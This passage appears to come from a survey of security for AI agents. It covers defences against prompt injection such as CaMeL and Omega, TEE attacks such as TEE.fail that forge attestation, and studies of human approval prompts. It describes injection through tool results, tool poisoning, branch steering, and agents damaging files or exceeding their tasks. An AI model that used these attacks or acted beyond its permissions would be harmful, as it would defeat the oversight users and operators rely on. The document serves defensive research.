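The AgentDojo benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated email, banking, Slack and travel accounts, with attacks hidden in the tools' results. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of the attacks while its performance on the tasks remained comparable.

Later reruns confirmed CaMeL's security but found that it reduced task completion much more than first reported. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, ran CaMeL's released code on the full benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without an attack, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. CaMeL's code had to run through an adapter, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

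Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL's policies cause much of its loss in task success. On the banking tasks, CaMeL succeeded in 18 of 48 runs with its policy checks on, about half its rate with them off. It blocked every attack in the runs that finished with the checks on, but some attacks succeeded when they were off.

They also worked out that fixing the plan in advance is generally enough to stop the attack in 97 of the 144 banking tests, which pair each of 16 tasks with nine attacks. In those 97, the attack needs a tool that the plan would never call. Only the other 47 test whether the system can control the data going into permitted calls.

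In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, most of CaMeL's failures occurred because the next step couldn't be known in advance. If the hotel's email contained instructions for downloading the receipt from a website instead of the receipt itself, the expense program would have no step for downloading it. The privileged model never sees a tool's output but writes the code to read it, so it also needs the output's format in advance.

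Some tasks conflict with the defence. One banking task requires the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In some of Garby and colleagues' runs, the model wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named. The plan was technically fixed, but the file's contents determined the actions, and two attacks succeeded this way with the policy checks off.

### Follow-up work in 2026

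Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail when agents work together, even if each agent uses CaMeL. In their example, a user asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The lead agent put text from a database into its instructions to a second agent, which treated all of those instructions as the user's request. An attacker's text in the database got the second agent to also email the applicants' details to an outsider.

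Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, and its interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across five models, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 but none against GPT-5.5, so these attacks can't show how much CaMeL would add to GPT-5.5's security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might still work on GPT-5.5.

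Success rates also fell less with stronger models. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the average success rate by another 3.2 points. All these tests ran without policies, so they don't include the downside that Garby and colleagues measured.

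For agents that work through a screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) combines CaMeL with a new way of planning, in which plans contain branches for different things that might appear on the screen. On a set of 60 tasks, each of three models completed about two-thirds within five attempts. An attacker who can't add a new action may still be able to steer the agent into a branch already in the plan. The paper calls this "branch steering", and CaMeL's separation of the two models does not prevent it.

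In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) let the agent write new programs after seeing results, as long as each program passes a compiler's checks before it runs. A program can open a file only if it holds an unforgeable token for the folder containing it; the file's path alone is not enough. The agent can give a sub-agent a token for a smaller folder. Garby and colleagues report that this system completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without policies but only 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. Letting the agent change its plan therefore recovered few of the tasks that strict policies rule out. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a similar system that blocked all but one attack on AgentDojo. In that case, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews that mentioned the attacker's hotel, which the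 benchmark counted as a successful attack.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks data. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a secret causes the program to change it. But if the secret causes the program to skip the change, the variable keeps its old value and stays public, even though that value now reveals something about the secret. Their system closes such gaps and has machine-checked proofs. It completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies on, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs.

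It gets more done partly because a plan can "endorse" untrusted data, or mark it as trusted. Without this, the agent can't pay a bill based on a file's contents. Both successful attacks used that task, with the attacker's payment details in the file. Blocking them would also have blocked the legitimate version of the task.

### AgenticOS: tokens in the operating system

CaMeL checks the calls the agent's own program makes. It does not confine other code on the machine, such as a malicious package the agent has installed. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) proposes moving the checks into the operating system. Its design assumes that an attacker may already have complete control of the agent's process.

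Before an agent starts, it submits a manifest listing the documents, network addresses, tools and outputs that its task needs. The system then builds a confined environment with functions for those things only. If the manifest lists no network addresses, the environment has no network functions. Each request needs a capability token tied to the agent's identity, the manifest, the chain of requests and a resource budget. A network permission specifies the address, the method, the type of data and the amount.

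A separate gateway keeps the passwords and access keys and carries out approved requests. The agent never receives these credentials, so hostile code in its process would find no login token to copy. For the expense agent, the manifest might include a function for submitting a claim but none for sending arbitrary data to the expense site.

Zhao and colleagues state four assumptions:

- The hardware or virtual machine keeps programs apart as intended.
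- The small kernel at the bottom of the system is correct, or at least simple enough to verify or audit thoroughly.
- Nobody has broken the cryptography behind the tokens, signatures and logs.
- The manifests, company policies, human approvals and records of available functions come from a trusted source.

AgenticOS is a conceptual design, and the paper reports no measurements of security, speed or completed tasks. Ordinary software could not run unmodified in the agent's environment. The component that checks requests and issues tokens would be more complex than the kernel, and an error there could let a forbidden request through. Zhao and colleagues suggest splitting this component into smaller parts to limit the damage from such an error.

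### A valid token for the wrong purpose

Suppose the currency server returns a false rate, and the agent claims $240 for a stay that cost $214. The macaroon allows the claim, because the amount is under $250 and the money goes to the employee. CaMeL would record that the amount depends on the currency server, but it would record the same thing if the rate were correct. A stricter token would not catch the error, though a check against a second source of exchange rates might.

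Actions that are each permitted can also do harm in combination. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that fetches internal data, summarises it, writes a document and uploads it, with permission for every step. AgenticOS would label the data and look for such dangerous sequences, but an agent could still leak information slowly through its choice of words or the timing of its requests. Repetition is a simpler problem. The macaroon limits each claim to $250 but not the number of claims, so the expense site would have to keep count.

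### How narrow a token can be

A token that covers only the right email would protect the rest of the mailbox. But nobody can name that email in advance, so the agent has to search the mailbox for it. The employee could restrict the search to messages the hotel sent during the week of the stay, if the mail provider supported such a limit. If the limit is too tight, the task fails, which tempts people to issue broad tokens that work every time.

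Long-lived tokens are similarly appealing. An employee who files claims every week may prefer one token for the year to a new one each time. Macaroons make narrow tokens easier to produce because the host program can derive one for each task without contacting the issuer, but someone still has to decide what access each task needs.

### Who writes the policy?

If the model chooses the restrictions after reading an untrusted email, the attacker may influence those restrictions. The host program could derive them from the employee's request alone, but the request may not contain enough detail. For example, "File my hotel claim" doesn't specify a maximum amount.

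AgenticOS has the same difficulty because it relies on trusted manifests, but the agent submits its own manifest and may be compromised. Zhao and colleagues propose that the system compare the manifest with the agent's code and ask a person to confirm high-risk actions. They acknowledge that no analysis can fully determine what arbitrary code is meant to do.

In Garby and colleagues' system, the developer of the tool library has to label every data source correctly and put a check on every sensitive action. The proofs show that the system follows those labels, but they don't show that the labels are correct. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested without policies partly because any particular set would have been arbitrary, but a company that deploys such a system has to choose one.

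## What does confidential computing protect?

A capability token limits what an agent may do with an account, but whoever controls the machine running the agent can copy the token from memory. Confidential computing reduces this risk by running a program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area whose memory other software on the machine, even the operating system, cannot read or change.

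This matters most when the agent runs on somebody else's computer. Suppose the company moves the expense agent from the laptop to a rented cloud server. The cloud operator controls the hypervisor, the software that runs customers' virtual machines, and can use it to control everything in an ordinary virtual machine.

### How the hardware keeps the operator out

Encryption commonly protects data on disks and networks, but a program has to decrypt data to work on it. On servers with a TEE, the processor encrypts the protected memory with a key that other software can't read, and decrypts it only inside the chip. The processor also controls access to that memory. AMD's processors, for example, keep a table of which virtual machine owns each block of memory, and use it to stop the hypervisor from tampering with the expense agent's blocks.

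The hypervisor still hands out memory and processor time, so it can slow the agent down or stop it altogether.

TEEs differ in how much they enclose. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, compare the main kinds:

| Technology | What it encloses |
|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Selected parts of a program |
| Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine |
| Arm Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) | A whole virtual machine, called a realm |
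| Nvidia Confidential Computing | Data and models in a server GPU's memory |

Most large language models run on GPUs. Without a protected GPU, the context window would leave the TEE each time the agent called the model. Forough and colleagues cite benchmarks in which GPU protection reduced throughput by only 4% to 8%.

A TEE that encloses a whole virtual machine lets developers move an existing agent into it with few changes. But, like an ordinary virtual machine, it doesn't automatically separate the programs inside, so each can become part of the trusted computing base.

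### How remote attestation works

A TEE is of little use if the operator can secretly load a different program into it. Remote attestation lets the company check what is running before it hands over any secrets. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, describe a sequence that would work like this for the expense agent:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the first software it loads. Each later component gets a hash of its own as it loads. These hashes are called measurements.
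2. The company sends a fresh random number as a challenge.
3. The software in the virtual machine creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. AMD's security processor then signs a report that contains the first measurement, the company's number and a hash of the public key. The later measurements accompany the report.
4. The company checks the signature and the number, and compares the measurements with those of the software it approved.
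5. If everything matches, the company uses the public key to set up an encrypted connection and sends the mail token through it.

The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old report. The hash of the public key ties the connection to the machine in the report. Without the hash, the operator could show the company a genuine report from one machine and receive the secrets on another.

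Bodea and colleagues used an automated proof tool to verify their protocol. They proved that if the hardware's own attestation works, a successful check gives the user a secure connection to a genuine copy of the researchers' system.

The company also needs to know which measurements to expect. If it approves software that nobody has examined, a match shows only that the server is running that software.

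### Omega: many agents in one protected machine

Bodea and colleagues designed their system, Omega, for a cloud where an attacker controls the hypervisor, host operating system, network and storage. Omega treats models, tools and other agents as untrusted until it has measured them. The researchers assume that these components then behave as their measurements indicate. Omega's threat model excludes physical attacks, denial of service and side channels, which reveal secrets indirectly through signs such as timing. The trusted computing base consists of the AMD and Nvidia hardware and the Omega software that runs and supervises the agents.

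Giving each agent its own protected virtual machine would be slow, since each machine takes about 18 seconds to start. Omega instead runs many agents in one protected virtual machine and separates them with privilege levels built into AMD's processors. A small monitor runs at the highest level, the supervising software runs at the next, and the agents and the model run at the lowest. Agents have no direct network access. The supervising software checks each tool call against a policy and records it in a log that reveals later tampering. Omega also returns a signed report with each result, so the user can check which model, agent code and policy produced that result.

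On a benchmark of web tasks, each turn took 7% longer on average with Omega than with ordinary virtual machines, and 36% longer than with containers. Omega was 5% to 20% faster than a system with one protected virtual machine per agent. These figures exclude the time to measure components. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, although Omega can reuse much of this work.

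The prototype did not yet use AMD's privilege levels, and the tests ran without the measured start-up described above. Bodea and colleagues estimate that the privilege levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time, so the speed figures are probably about right. But the tests provide no evidence that the barrier between agents and the supervising software works.

The researchers also tested Omega's policies against five kinds of attack that planted instructions in the agent's context. About 98% of the attacks succeeded without the policies and none succeeded with them, although blocking one kind depended on the user refusing to confirm the action. The researchers wrote the policies specifically for these attacks. The policy checker could block the same calls on an ordinary server, but the TEE keeps the cloud operator from switching the checker off or changing its rules.

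### AgenTEE: separate realms on one device

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) applies confidential computing to phones and other personal devices. It puts the agent, the model and third-party apps in separate realms. Each company attests its own realm before sending its model or code there. The realms then attest one another and exchange data through shared memory that the device's operating system can't read. A hostile currency app in its own realm could not read the host program's memory or access keys.

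AgenTEE assumes that the companies supplying the agent, model and apps don't trust one another or the device's operating system. They do trust Arm's hardware and firmware, including a monitor of about 27,000 lines of code that takes over the security role of a hypervisor of about 300,000 lines. Its threat model excludes physical attacks and hardware side channels.

The user, however, has to trust the device's ordinary operating system, because an app there passes the user's request to the agent. Malware that controlled this operating system could alter the request before it reached the realm. AgenTEE therefore protects the companies' models, prompts and keys better than it protects the user's instructions.

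Abdollahi and colleagues compared AgenTEE with the same software running as ordinary processes. The times are medians over nine queries.

| Agent and model | Ordinary processes | AgenTEE | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, GPT2-Medium | 93.45 s | 98.25 s | 5.14% |
| Chatbot, Llama 3.2 1B | 277.80 s | 289.55 s | 4.23% |
| Travel planner, GPT2-Medium | 163.82 s | 170.77 s | 4.24% |
| Travel planner, Llama 3.2 1B | 462.31 s | 485.18 s | 4.95% |

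The paper gives an overhead of 4.08% for the last row, but the overhead calculated from its times is 4.95%. Both figures are below the paper's reported upper limit of 5.15%.

These answers took minutes because the researchers used a prototype version of Arm's CCA on an inexpensive board, as no hardware with CCA was on sale. The proportion of added time might differ on a modern phone. The researchers timed only exchanges between the agent and the model, so it is unknown how much time putting third-party apps in realms would add.

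### What agents need beyond a protected model call

Most confidential computing for language models protects a single exchange, in which a user sends a prompt and gets an answer. According to Forough and colleagues, that work applies only partly to agents, which also save memories, call tools and delegate tasks.

Saved memory can be out of date even if nobody has read or altered it. A cloud operator who can't decrypt the expense agent's records might still restore yesterday's copy, and the agent could then file the same claim twice. Omega guards against this by numbering each entry with a counter that the operator can't turn back.

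Tool calls take data outside the TEE. Once the agent has sent an amount to the currency server, the agent's TEE can't control what the server does with it. The operator may also learn from the traffic which service the agent contacted, when, and how much data it sent.

If the expense agent delegates part of the job to a second agent, which then calls a tool, attestation can identify the code at each stage. It can't show that the final action is one the employee authorised, because the authorisation exists only as ordinary language in the agents' contexts. Forough and colleagues conclude that some of the hardware is ready for limited use, but that no established system yet combines the parts into complete protection for agents.

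### Why a poisoned description passes attestation

Suppose the currency server sends a tool description that contains a hidden instruction to the model, an attack known as tool poisoning. The model reads the description inside the TEE, where it arrived through the proper connection. The agent's code hasn't changed, so its measurements still match and the company's check succeeds. If the model follows the instruction, the TEE runs the harmful tool call as it would a legitimate one.

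The company could attest the currency server as well. Bodea and colleagues list tool attestation as Omega's defence against tool poisoning, and they did not test this attack because, they argue, the design prevents it. But attestation has the same limit as pinning. It can catch a tool description that changed after approval, but if the description was already poisoned when the company approved it, the measurement will still match because the approved version contains the hostile text.

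Attestation is more useful for remote servers whose operators publish their code. The company could check that such a server runs the published program, as long as it can build the program itself and get the same measurement. Forough and colleagues describe AttestMCP, an extension of the Model Context Protocol that adds attestation to the connection between an agent and a tool server. They stress that it does not establish whether the server's content is true, so a false exchange rate would still get through. A model that somebody tampered with during training will also pass attestation, because the tampering happened before the measurement.

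### The physical attacks of 2025

Omega and AgenTEE assume that nobody tampers with the hardware. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that require opening the server. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Memory type | What it defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 | Memory protection in Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
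| WireTap | Not given here | DDR4 | Secrecy of Intel SGX data, including attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5, which is newer | Secrecy of Intel SGX and TDX attestation keys, and of signing keys inside AMD SEV-SNP |

KU Leuven reported the cost of Battering RAM, which its researchers developed with the University of Birmingham. A group mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed the other two attacks. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Attackers also no longer need a specialist laboratory.

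All three attacks exploit the way server TEEs encrypt memory (Goodin, 2025, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*). The encryption is deterministic, which means that the same data at the same memory address always looks the same when encrypted, as long as the key doesn't change (*TEE Anchor*, 2026). Somebody watching the memory can therefore recognise repeated values without the key. Early versions of SGX, made for personal computers, used stronger encryption but covered only a small amount of memory. Chip makers gave up that strength so that TEEs could cover the much larger memory of servers.

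In TEE.fail's most serious result, Chuang and colleagues extracted a key used to authenticate Intel's attestation reports from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign reports for software that wasn't running in a TEE. If the expense agent's cloud operator had such a key, the operator could read everything while all of the company's checks succeeded. The key can also be used to authenticate reports about software on other computers, so the damage isn't limited to the machine that the attacker opened.

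The researchers could also pass Nvidia's check with an attestation from a different computer, because Nvidia's reports weren't tied to a particular virtual machine. They used this to run a chat application for language models without any protection while it appeared to be inside a TEE.

### How the chip makers replied

Intel and AMD said that such physical attacks are outside what their TEEs promise to stop. Intel (2025) did not plan to issue a CVE for WireTap or Battering RAM, and noted that an integrity setting on some newer processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept the same position on the later attack in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD planned no mitigations for either attack on its chips (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025; *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls,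 together with protections such as Intel's TDX, reduce the risk to its GPUs.

The chipmakers have a technical reason for not offering a patch. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not change how existing processors encrypt memory, and SecurityWeek reports that software and firmware updates can't fix Battering RAM either. When a fix was possible, AMD has sometimes patched flaws outside the stated limits of its protection. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes updates from December 2025 for a different flaw that also required physical access.

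Customers could easily have missed the exclusion of physical attacks. Goodin found more than a dozen organisations whose descriptions of TEEs were confusing, misleading or false on this point. Nvidia had claimed protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and an Anthropic post about protecting chats had also said the TEE guarded against physical attacks.

### Attacks that need only software

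Results from 2026 are more troubling for cloud customers, because a cloud operator, which confidential computing is supposed to keep out, could carry out these attacks without opening a server. In an attack called Fabricked, a malicious cloud host gains full access to the memory of virtual machines protected by AMD SEV-SNP and can forge their attestation reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that the attack worked every time.

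*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another software attack, which extracts a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The keys that sign a chip's attestation reports are derived from this secret. Installing the latest firmware may not restore trust in a chip whose secret has already been extracted, because the company relies on those signatures to learn which firmware the chip is running.

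An attack called TDXRay lets a malicious host use side channels such as timing to infer private data from Intel's protected virtual machines. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says developers can prevent this by following Intel's guidance for software inside the TEE. A company running an agent may not be able to do that alone, because other developers may have written much of the software that handles its data, including the program that runs the model.

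### Which deployments are most exposed?

Physical attacks are hardest in the data centres of large cloud providers, which restrict who can reach the servers. The remaining risks include a dishonest maintenance worker, tampering before delivery and a government order. A company that uses a large provider therefore relies on the provider's guards and staff as well as the chip.

The danger is greater where strangers supply the machines. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with their own server if it passes attestation, so an operator who might want to cheat has physical access to the hardware. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could break the protections of BuilderNet, which handles millions of dollars' worth of transactions a month, and of Secret Network, which runs private contracts. They also broke the protections of applications built with dstack, a toolkit for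 running software in TEEs. An agent that rents computing power from such a network could face the same risk.

After learning of the attacks, some of these services began checking where a server is or accepting only particular processors. Secret Network stopped accepting new machines and limited itself to a list of known ones. *TEE Anchor* proposes endorsement by organisations as a further check. Intel says platform owners can already use certificates during attestation to identify the machines they control. Such checks make a forged report less useful, but they bring back some of the need to trust the operator, which TEEs were meant to remove.

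Phones pose a similar problem, because their owners always have physical access. AgenTEE is meant to protect companies' secrets on devices that malicious users may control, yet its threat model excludes physical attacks. The 2025 experiments targeted memory modules in servers and don't show whether a comparable attack would work on a phone.

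## Which approach stops which attack?

The table below shows how well each of the three approaches works against each of the five attacker positions. "Stopped" means the attacker would have to break the barrier itself. "Limited" means an attack can still work, but the attacker gains less from it. "Untouched" means the approach makes little or no difference. The entries are judgements based on separate studies and assume the company has configured each approach well.

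| Attacker | Processes and sandboxes | Capability tokens | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text supplier | Limited: the text still reaches a model, but that model may have access to less | Limited: a misled agent can do only what its tokens allow | Untouched: the text arrives as ordinary input |
| Browser extension | Untouched: its commands look like the user's | Limited: caps on amounts and recipients still apply | Untouched: a genuine agent carries out the forged command |
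| Confined app | Stopped, unless it shares a screen or folder with the agent | Limited: a tool server can demand a token, but a tap on the screen needs none | Untouched: the screen is outside the protected memory |
| Same-user code | Untouched: a sandbox around the agent doesn't confine other programs | Limited: a stolen token may expire or need a separate key | Limited: it can't read the agent's memory but can alter the user's requests |
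| Layer below | Untouched: the attacker controls the kernel that enforces the sandbox | Limited: remote services still check each token | Limited: the operator can't read an intact TEE, but researchers have broken several |

Confidential computing gives no protection in three of the five rows, although its reliance on hardware may make it look like the strongest approach. It keeps other software out of the agent's memory, but a hostile email still gets in because the host program puts it there. The hardware is meant for the attack in the bottom row, against which a sandbox gives no protection.

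A sandbox fails against an extension because it restricts which files and addresses the agent can reach, but not who can give the agent orders. The agent needs the employee's webmail and expense site to do its job, so an extension that commands the agent can use them too. A sandbox would still protect files outside it. In the ThisBash demonstration, for example, a virtual machine around the desktop app could have kept the installed package away from the rest of the laptop.

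IsolateGPT and CaMeL have a similar weakness because both trust the user's request and build their plans from it. If an extension forged the request, they would protect the resulting plan from interference.

For code running as the same user, the effect of sandboxing depends on which program is sandboxed. Sandboxing the wallpaper app moves it up a row in the table, but sandboxing the agent leaves the wallpaper app with all its access.

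Tokens help a little in every row because the service that receives a request, which often runs on another computer, can check the token. The check works no matter how the attacker gained control of the agent, but it enforces only the limits set on the token before the attacker got it.

### The expense claim with a hostile currency server

Suppose the company uses all three approaches. The currency server runs in its own sandbox, where it can't access the employee's files and can connect to only one network address, a source of exchange rates. The agent's token for the expense site allows claims of up to $250, payable only to the employee's payroll account. The agent runs in a TEE.

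If the server tries to copy the receipts folder, the sandbox stops it. If the server's tool description leads the model to put private mail into a conversion request, the sandbox doesn't keep the mail from the server, because the host program delivers it. The sandbox does stop the server from sending the mail on to its developer, unless the developer also runs the source of exchange rates. The TEE makes no difference, but the host program could keep the mail from reaching the server by allowing only an amount and two currency codes in each request.

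A false exchange rate is harder to stop. The inflated $240 claim described earlier would pass all three approaches. The employee still has to approve the claim, but would notice the error only by checking the rate.

### The expense claim with a hostile extension

Now suppose the currency server is honest, but the note-taking extension changes the amount after the agent has filled in the form. The sandbox and the TEE don't help, because the change happens on a web page outside both. The token can help only if the agent files the claim with a tool that sends the token to the expense site. The token's limits then apply, and the extension may not be involved at all. If the agent fills in the web form instead, the site relies on the employee's ordinary login, so those limits don't apply.

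An extension that can command the agent could also make it file a second claim. Under the token, the money would go to the employee's own account, so a stranger would gain little. The mailbox is more exposed if the agent's mail token covers all of it, because the agent could then hand over all the mail.

### Where MCP-DPT finds defences thin

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts 49 attacks by the layer of an MCP system that should stop each one. It uses six layers: the model, the host program, the client software, the server, the network connection, and the registries and supply chain.

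Each attack has a primary layer, which is the earliest place with enough authority and information to prevent it, and a secondary layer, which limits the damage if prevention fails. For a server that turns hostile after approval, the primary layer is the registry, because it can vet the server before anyone installs it. The secondary layer is the host program, because the hostile behaviour appears only when the server runs. These assignments are based on who controls each part of the system, not how often an attack happens or succeeds.

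They then judged which attacks each of 13 existing defences could address. The table gives the highest coverage any single defence reached in each layer.

| Layer | Best coverage by one defence |
|---|---|
| Model | 44% |
| Host program | 38% |
| Client software | 36% |
| Server | 50% |
| Network connection | 50% |
| Registries and supply chain | 100% |

The low figure for the host program matters most because MCP makes the host program responsible for keeping servers from interfering with one another. Rostamzadeh and colleagues conclude that developers tend to put defences where tools are easiest to inspect. Only two of the 13 directly protect the model's choice of tools and arguments. They also note that isolation limits the consequences of hostile intent but doesn't detect it, which fits the many "limited" entries in the comparison above.

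These percentages are rough because they count the kinds of attack a defence is in a position to address, and the researchers did not test whether it would succeed. The paper is also inconsistent: it describes registries as among the best-protected layers in one place and as underdefended in another, and it states that only one defence covers any network attacks although its table lists three. The finding about host programs doesn't depend on either point. The study covers attacks through MCP, so it provides little evidence about browser extensions or malware already on the laptop.

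### What a valid approval would have to show

All three approaches leave some decisions to a person. A sandbox can prompt for approval before connecting to a new network address, and a token system can do the same before a payment. Neither can determine from the request alone whether the employee wants this particular claim.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, set out what an approval needs in order to protect an action:

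- The agent must be unable to produce the approval itself.
- The approval must apply to one exact action, including every detail that affects the result.
- Trusted software must write what the person sees, using the action itself and not the agent's description of it.
- The approval must expire and work only once.

European payment rules already require something similar. The code that authorises a remote payment must be tied to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code.

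For the expense claim, the employee's phone might show "$214 to your payroll account" and sign a cryptographic hash of that exact claim. The expense site would accept only that signed claim. A passkey, a signing key stored on the phone, can provide the signature but does not display what it signs, so the employee depends on whatever software draws the screen to show the claim accurately.

Kodathala and colleagues examined ten current systems for running agents and found none that produced a record of approval an outsider could verify. They also checked whether an action could change after a person approved it. This was possible in four of the eight systems they could test.

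In another test, 15 language models stood in for the approver. They caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's own description and 98% when trusted software described the action. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. A second device added no measurable protection over a trusted prompt on the same computer.

That last result holds only if the computer isn't compromised. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) proved that if the agent controls the person's computer, a remote service can't be sure that an approval came from the person without a trusted device outside the agent's control. The device must also prove where its signing keys came from, which ordinary authenticator apps generally can't do. A trusted prompt on the laptop may therefore be enough against a hostile email, but not against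 malware that controls the laptop.

A browser can provide the simpler kind of protection. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built a browser that reads the recipient, amount and destination from the form the agent is about to submit. The browser shows these details on a card in its own interface, where the web page can't change them, and checks the form again just before sending it. Across five models, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without the card and never with it. The agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks. But the attackers in these tests controlled web pages, not extensions, and a program simulated the user.

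### How often people approve without checking

A faithful display helps only if somebody reads it. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. That alone is weak evidence that they weren't reading the prompts, since most of the commands were probably safe. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they did not approve everything by habit.

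Anthropic also commissioned a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing prompts with that classifier. The testers also had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Even so, a refusal rate this low is a serious problem for any defence whose last step is asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

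People without a software background did better in a different kind of test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the task. They may have wanted some of these, since 88% approved a call to the airport but only 21% approved a public post about the trip. The prompts described each action in plain language, which coding agents often don't do.

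*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files (some cases involved both). Interviews and surveys can also mislead designers who treat approval as a sign of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that software practitioners may keep approving because they are tired or under pressure to deliver.

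### Can an isolated agent still be useful?

People use agents because they can read an email, look something up and act on the result without being told each step. Strict isolation interferes with this, and the protections in ACE and CaMeL made both systems fail many harmless tasks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs its own configuration.

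Users can turn off barriers they find tiresome, so a strict system may protect them less than a looser one they leave on. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

The reply is that narrower permissions can reduce interruptions, because an agent confined to safe actions doesn't have to ask about each one. There is good evidence for this:

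| System | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Claude Code's sandbox | 84% fewer permission prompts in Anthropic's own use |
| Cursor's sandbox | Agents stopped 40% less often |
| ConLeash | 41.9% of tool calls needed no new approval |

The first figure comes from Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* and the second from Cursor, which makes a coding agent. Both companies measured their own products, and fewer prompts don't by themselves show that agents did less harm. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Anthropic says MCP servers still run directly on the user's computer unless the user runs all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a broader sandbox. So an employee could see far fewer prompts while the currency server kept its full access.

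ConLeash, presented in *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra et al., 2026), manages permissions for individual tool calls. It offers choices such as "search this folder" instead of permission to search anywhere, and asks again only when a call goes beyond what the user has allowed. In a study with 16 people, 13 said they normally used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. With ConLeash, participants chose lasting permissions 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts, but each permission covered much less. The design assumes that servers are not malicious, so the results don't show that ConLeash would contain a hostile currency server.

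Yan's study is the main evidence against relying on rules that users write. Some participants set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. This cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of unnecessary actions these participants blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who decided every case. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. Setting the rules also took time, so the total time spent supervising the agent did not reliably fall.

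Automated review reduces interruptions further. OpenAI reports that, in a sample of internal use from March 2026, its reviewer approved 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox. Including actions that stayed inside the sandbox, 99.93% of all actions went ahead. Both figures measure convenience, so a reviewer that approved every request would score higher.

Narrow permissions are easiest to justify when the task's needs are obvious. The company can confine the currency server, for example, with almost no inconvenience to the employee. The agent has to search the mailbox, so the company could let it read more widely there but tightly limit where it can send what it reads, and ask the employee only about the final claim.

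## What do safety cases for agents assume about the environment?

After setting up its barriers and permissions, a company still has to decide whether the expense agent is safe enough to use. The nuclear and aviation industries make such decisions using safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. AI developers have begun to write them too. The setting matters because an argument that holds on a clean test machine may fail on a laptop with a hostile browser extension.

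### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Many safety cases use a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, describe its parts:

- A claim is a statement about the world, such as "the agent files hotel claims correctly".
- An argument links a claim to more specific claims below it. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. Substitution replaces it with a similar claim that is easier to test.
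- Evidence supports the most specific claims. It might be a test result, a log, an expert's opinion or a mathematical proof.
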